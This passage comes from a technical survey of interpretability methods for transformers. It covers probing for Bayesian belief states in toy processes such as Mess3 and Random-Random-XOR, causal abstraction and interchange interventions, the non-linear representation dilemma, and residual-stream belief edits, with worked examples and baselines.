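All these studies assume that the activations already contain the belief in a form that a probe can read. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, describe networks that finish computing the belief in the last normalization. Their sequences consist of shuffled triples. Each triple has a "parent" symbol, which takes one of two equally likely values, and two "children", which each match the parent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context.

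At a probability of 0.8, one child gives odds of 4 to 1 for the parent's value, and two children that agree give 16 to 1. Log-odds add, so the second child doubles the evidence. If one child contributes $\lambda$, the log-odds before the parent appears can be $-2\lambda$, $-\lambda$, 0, $\lambda$ or $2\lambda$.

In all 45 trained transformers, the activations after attention separated only three of these five values along the direction that carries the belief. Attention averages the symbols in the context, so two agreeing children produce the same displacement in that direction as one child. But a second child shrinks the rest of the vector, and the final normalization divides by the vector's size, which enlarges the belief component. This accounts for most of the missing factor of two.

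If a probe read only this direction, its results would suggest that the network does not distinguish one child from two, although the network's predictions distinguish them well. A flexible probe could combine the direction with the size of the vector, as the normalization does. The layer therefore contains the causal state, but not yet in the form that the output uses.

### A process, baseline and target that make the result diagnostic

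A probe result is more informative about a network when neither the recent symbols nor the next-symbol probabilities determine the causal state. The processes differ greatly in how much these two reveal about the state.

| Process | Next-symbol probabilities determine the state or belief | What an ideal observer gets from the last four symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Yes | 99.5% of the variance |
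| FRDN | No | The exact belief for 94% of pasts |
| Even process, after a 0 | Yes | The right state for 92% of pasts |
| Random-Random-XOR | No | The right state for 58% of pasts |

Random-Random-XOR is the hardest of the four because recent symbols give little information about where the triples begin. Given only the last two symbols, all three positions in the triple are equally likely, so even an ideal observer does no better than chance, at one third. The best possible accuracy rises to one half with three symbols and 7/12 with four. Locating the triples reliably requires a longer history.

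For processes like these, researchers can calculate the score of an ideal observer with a short memory, as in the table. This is a stricter baseline than a linear probe on recent symbols, which might miss a relation such as exclusive-or. If a probe beats the ideal four-symbol observer on new pasts, the activations must contain information about older symbols. In exact arithmetic, an untrained transformer's activations also contain such information, so a good score might reflect only the architecture. Researchers therefore have to run the same probe on the untrained network for comparison.

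Averages can still hide errors on pasts whose recent symbols don't determine the causal state. Testing on pairs of pasts that share their last $k$ symbols but belong to different causal states can reveal them. For $k = 8$, one such pair on the Even process is a 0 followed by eight 1s and a 0 followed by nine 1s. A recent-token baseline limited to eight symbols must give both the same answer, so it is wrong on at least one.

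The choice of target matters just as much. For processes like Mess3, the full belief is a better target than the hidden state, but part of it may be visible in the output. On Random-Random-XOR, a researcher could use only pasts after which the next symbol is a fair coin toss, and test whether the probe can identify which of the three coin-toss states applies. The next-symbol probabilities cannot distinguish these states because they are the same in all three.

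The network must also have learned the process. Its excess loss should be small relative to how much knowing the past can reduce the loss. On Random-Random-XOR, an observer who knows where the triples begin can predict every third symbol, which reduces the loss by one bit per three symbols, or 0.23 nats per symbol. An excess of 0.02 nats per symbol would be less than a tenth of that reduction.

None of the published experiments meets all these conditions. Shai and colleagues trained a network that predicts the right process well, and they have released the saved models. Running the same regression on the untrained weights, and scoring both networks on the three coin-toss states, would show how much of the belief geometry came from training.

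## Why interventions do not remove the problem

Interventions can show that decoded information affects a network's output, which a probe cannot do, but they do not remove the problem raised by the argument from injectivity. In an intervention, researchers edit the network's activations so that the causal state becomes B instead of A. If the predictions change accordingly, the output must depend on what they edited. X's activation swaps were a simple test of this kind. But researchers still need a map that specifies where the state is in the activations and how to change it, and a flexible enough map can perform the computation attributed to the network, just as a flexible probe can.

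Suppose one layer stores a past of the Even process as a binary fraction $a$, and later layers compute the parity. Appending a 1 to the past changes $a$ to $(1+a)/2$ and always switches the state. For example, the past 10011, stored as 0.78125, leaves the process in state A. The edit changes the fraction to 0.890625, which represents 100111, and the network then predicts a 1 with certainty. The intervention succeeds even though the edited layer stores only the symbols. To set the state to B from any past, the researcher must know whether the process is already in B, so the rule for the edit has to compute the parity.

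### Causal abstraction in a small example

Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. We treat a network and a proposed algorithm as two systems whose parts we can set by hand, and we check whether corresponding changes have corresponding effects. A common example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches, $B_2$ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

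An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it would have had on another input. For example, if the input is two diamonds followed by a circle and a square, then $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, so the answer is "no". If we copy in $B_1 = 0$ from an input whose first two shapes differ from each other, both variables are 0 and the answer becomes "yes".

To do the same in a network, a researcher needs an alignment map $\phi$. This is an invertible function that turns a layer's activation vector into a new list of equally many numbers, some of which stand for $B_1$, some for $B_2$ and the rest for neither. The researcher applies $\phi$ to the vectors of both inputs, copies the numbers for $B_1$ from one list to the other, and converts the result back into activations:

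$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi_{B_1}(h_{\text{source}}),\ \phi_{\text{rest}}(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

The later layers then run on $h'$. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

If a network has one unit for $B_1$ and another for $B_2$, the map can leave the activations as they are. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a less obvious case, a circuit in which unit $D_1$ holds whether the first pair matches and unit $D_2$ holds the final answer, which the output copies. No unit holds the result of the second comparison, but we can define $B_2$ as 1 if $D_1 = D_2$ and 0 otherwise, and this map is invertible.

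For the diamonds, the circle and the square, $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$, so the map gives $B_2 = 0$. Setting $B_1$ to 0 while keeping $B_2$ at 0 requires $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$. The output changes from "no" to "yes" because this edit reverses the unit that holds the answer. The algorithm predicts the same change, and the circuit's output matches the algorithm's prediction in every test of this kind.

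The intervention would fail with any linear map. After a linear edit, $D_2$ is the sum of a term from the source input and a term from the base input. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the terms from two sources with $B_1 = 0$ and $B_1 = 1$, and let $k_0$ and $k_1$ be the terms from two bases with $B_2 = 0$ and $B_2 = 1$. To give the right answers, $g_0 + k_0$ and $g_1 + k_1$ must be above the output's threshold, and $g_0 + k_1$ and $g_1 + k_0$ must be below it. This is impossible because both pairs of sums have the same total, $g_0 + g_1 + k_0 + k_1$.

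### Any algorithm for any network that solves the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
2. Every layer is injective.
3. From every layer, each possible answer is reachable, meaning that some activation vector makes the later layers give that answer without a tie.
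4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the order of the computation, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer, starting with the vectors that can reach a layer before anyone edits it. There are only countably many, so the map can turn each vector into a list of numbers that are each unique to that vector. By injectivity, any one of these numbers identifies the input and any edits in earlier layers, so it determines the value of whichever variable the researcher assigns to it.

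An interchange then creates mixtures, lists that combine numbers from different inputs. Each mixture determines the values of the algorithm's variables, and therefore the algorithm's answer. The inverse map only has to turn the mixture into some activation vector that makes the later layers give that answer. A whole region of vectors does this, by the third assumption and the continuity of the network. The region contains uncountably many vectors and there are only countably many mixtures, so the map can always send a new mixture to an unused vector.

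The first half of this proof repeats the argument for probes, with the map, rather than the network, computing the variable. The second half has no counterpart in probing, because a probe never writes anything back to the network. To produce a suitable vector, the map must account for the later layers as well as the encoding. The conclusion is also narrower, because a flexible probe can decode any function of the past, while the theorem covers only algorithms whose final answers agree with the network's. The theorem does not restrict the intermediate variables of those algorithms.

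Sutter and colleagues also prove that a randomly initialised transformer is injective when we take the vectors at all positions together. Nikolaou and colleagues extend this to trained transformers and to the vector at the last position alone, so the second assumption is reasonable for the networks that researchers probe.

### Alignment with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training can find such maps. They compared maps that only select neurons, linear maps that can rotate or reflect the activation vector, and nonlinear maps made of reversible neural networks. They selected neurons by greedy search, adding one at a time for each variable, and trained the other maps by gradient descent. In each case they tried to make the edited network's answers match the algorithm's, then scored the result on new examples.

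A small network with three layers of 16 units learned to solve the hierarchical equality task almost perfectly. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the two comparisons are no longer represented there. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. On a randomly initialised network, the most complex maps reached more than 80% in the best of five runs, although guessing would be right about half the time. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached higher accuracy.

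The theorem doesn't cover these results, since the inputs are real numbers and a random network doesn't solve the task. A random network can still give the right answers after an edit because the map determines the vector that the network's later layers receive.

The second task was indirect object identification, in which a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm's variable records whether the names appear in the same order both times or are reversed the second time. Sutter and colleagues used four language models from the Pythia series, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised versions of all four.

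In the largest model, an eight-layer map was close to perfect throughout training, even before the model began to master the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

The clearest experiment is one in which Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used. The task was to compute

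$$(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R),$$

where $P$, $Q$ and $R$ each record whether a pair of inputs is equal. One algorithm computes the two bracketed terms and combines them. Another computes $Q$ and $P \vee R$ and then requires both. The answers are always the same. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. In that layer, linear maps gave the first algorithm a perfect score and the second about 75%. When they trained a network on the second algorithm instead, linear maps gave that one a perfect score and the first about 65%. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost vanished in the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly in the second.

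### Learnability, linearity and complexity

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that training can find it or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues agree, and some of their results support this. They tested an algorithm for hierarchical equality whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The nonlinear map could reach 99% training accuracy on 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% on the full 1.28 million. It probably lacked the capacity to represent the complicated function in the proof.

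In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from training. Sutter and colleagues also ran a stricter test with entirely different names, and found no successful alignment with the random model. On the fully trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did fairly well. For causal states, a similar test would train the map on pasts with short runs of 1s and test it on longer runs.

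But success on new inputs doesn't rule out maps that do the computation themselves. The test inputs for hierarchical equality were new random numbers, and the maps still aligned the algorithm with a random network far better than chance. As with probes, the result depends on how much the test examples differ from the training examples.

A second reply is to allow only linear maps. With a linear map, one cannot pick a convenient vector for each mixture separately, so the proof doesn't apply. Linear maps gave the correct result for both networks whose algorithm Sutter and colleagues knew. But the restriction assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that these maps can learn some of the task themselves.

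The third reply is that the complexity of the map is informative. If a random model needs a deep nonlinear map and a trained one needs only a rotation, training has made the variable easier to manipulate. Comparing the complexity of the maps is the intervention counterpart of comparing codelengths. The same reasoning supports using the untrained network as a baseline. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rises substantially with training, but the eight-layer map scores about equally well before and after, so its score is not evidence of learning.

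Linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, while unrestricted maps find any variable in any network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They are inclined to trust the linear maps in the Pythia experiment because the accuracy of those maps follows the model's performance, but they say they cannot formalize this intuition.

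### Which maps an explanation may use

By Geiger and colleagues' definition, a system implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of translations, which re-describe the system in terms of new variables. The circuit that directly computes its answer implements the two-comparison algorithm if we allow translations like the one above, but not if we allow only linear ones.

They argue that the choice should depend on what we want from a computational explanation, which they connect with generalization and prediction. An explanation usually implies that some part of the system represents a property, so looser rules for translations also allow more claims about representation. For such a claim, they require that the part carry information about the property, that the system use that information, and that the part be able to misrepresent the property.

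Probes test the first criterion, and interventions aim to test the second. The third adds a reason to prefer simple algorithms. Suppose a network tracks the parity of the Even process but makes a mistake after a run of exactly 19 1s. We could say that it misrepresents the state there, or we could propose a different algorithm that includes the mistake and fits the network perfectly, in which case there is no misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues observe that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we are willing to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse.

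Their evidence on linear maps is mixed. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, sets of neurons did not match the algorithm's variables, but a rotation was enough to reveal those variables. As of 2025, they knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model. But they cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences and stored the symbols in a clearly nonlinear way. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable first choice for causal states, but a failed linear intervention would not prove that the state is absent.

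### Writing a belief into the residual stream

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a restricted intervention of this kind on belief states. The data come from two artificial agents that respond to each other. Each agent has hidden states, and the symbol it receives from the other selects the probabilities for its next step. One agent is a version of Mess3 and the other has two hidden states. An observer who starts with independent beliefs about the two agents can update each belief separately, because the joint belief remains a product of one belief per agent.

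After a four-layer transformer was trained on the symbols that the agents exchange, a linear probe on its final layer recovered both beliefs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the agents' roles were swapped, the probe reached at least 0.83 even before the transformer was trained, so high decodability alone is weak evidence here that the transformer learned to represent the beliefs.

To change a belief, Ehrlich and colleagues fitted a map in the opposite direction to a probe, from beliefs to activations:

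$$h \approx c + E_1 b_1 + E_2 b_2,$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the beliefs about the two agents. They took a different belief $b_1'$ from the same position in another sequence and added $E_1(b_1' - b_1)$ to the activations at the last position, leaving the other agent's belief as it was. They then compared the network's output with the prediction of an ideal Bayesian observer who holds $b_1'$ and $b_2$. The score is the fraction of the gap that the edit closes:

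$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{edited output} \,\|\, \text{Bayesian prediction})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original output} \,\|\, \text{Bayesian prediction})}.$$

Excluding the roughly one case in four where the old and new beliefs give almost the same prediction, the edits closed about 98% of the gap between the two predictions. Partial edits also worked. When an edit went halfway between two beliefs, the output was at least 16 times closer to the Bayesian prediction for the intermediate belief than to the prediction for either original belief.

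Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on the answers the maps were supposed to produce. Ehrlich and colleagues fitted their map only to the activations, so it could not learn which output each edit should cause. Their result therefore shows that the network's output depends on these directions in the activations, and in the right way, which decodability alone does not show. The output need not depend in this way on the direction that a probe reads. Ehrlich and colleagues found that probes sometimes pick up small variations that mirror the belief but have little effect on the output, and that inverting the probes did not reliably edit beliefs.

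However, the edit comes after the last layer, where only the final normalization and the output matrix remain. If we ignore the normalization, the network's scores are a linear function of the activations, $z = Wh$, plus a constant. Since $c + E_1 b_1 + E_2 b_2$ is the best linear fit to the activations, multiplying it by $W$ gives the best linear fit to the scores. An edit therefore changes the scores by exactly what this fit predicts. A good predictor's scores must match the logarithms of the correct probabilities. If those logarithms are nearly linear in the beliefs, the edit has to work, however the earlier layers computed the activations.

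For the Mess3 agent they are nearly linear, as they are for Mess3 on its own. The joint probability of the next pair of symbols is also a product of one factor per agent, so its logarithm is a sum, which explains why one belief can change without affecting the other. The test is even narrower for the second agent, because its belief varies in three dimensions but the next prediction depends on only one of them, the probability of the action that agent is about to reveal. So the experiment is good evidence about how the network reads out its prediction, but weak evidence about how it updates its beliefs.

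The method didn't work well for every process. In two further pairings, Ehrlich and colleagues combined Mess3 with an agent based on the Simple Nonunifilar Source. In the first, edits closed 74% of the gap for Mess3 and 90% for the nonunifilar agent. In the second, edits closed 69% of the gap for the nonunifilar agent, but edits to the Mess3 belief moved the output further from the target, scoring −41%. Removing the part of the edit that overlapped with the nonunifilar agent's encoding raised the Mess3 score only to 14%.

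The cause remains open, but it may be the logarithms. Right after the Simple Nonunifilar Source emits a $b$, it cannot emit another, so the ideal score for $b$ is minus infinity, but a few symbols later the score is moderate. No linear function of the belief can follow this change closely, even if the network tracks the belief well.

An edit in an earlier layer would test more than the readout. On Random-Random-XOR, for example, a researcher could replace one coin-toss state with another before the last attention layer. The prediction for the next symbol should stay the same, but if later positions use the edited state, the prediction for the symbol after that should change. If it did not change, later positions might have recomputed the state from the original symbols.
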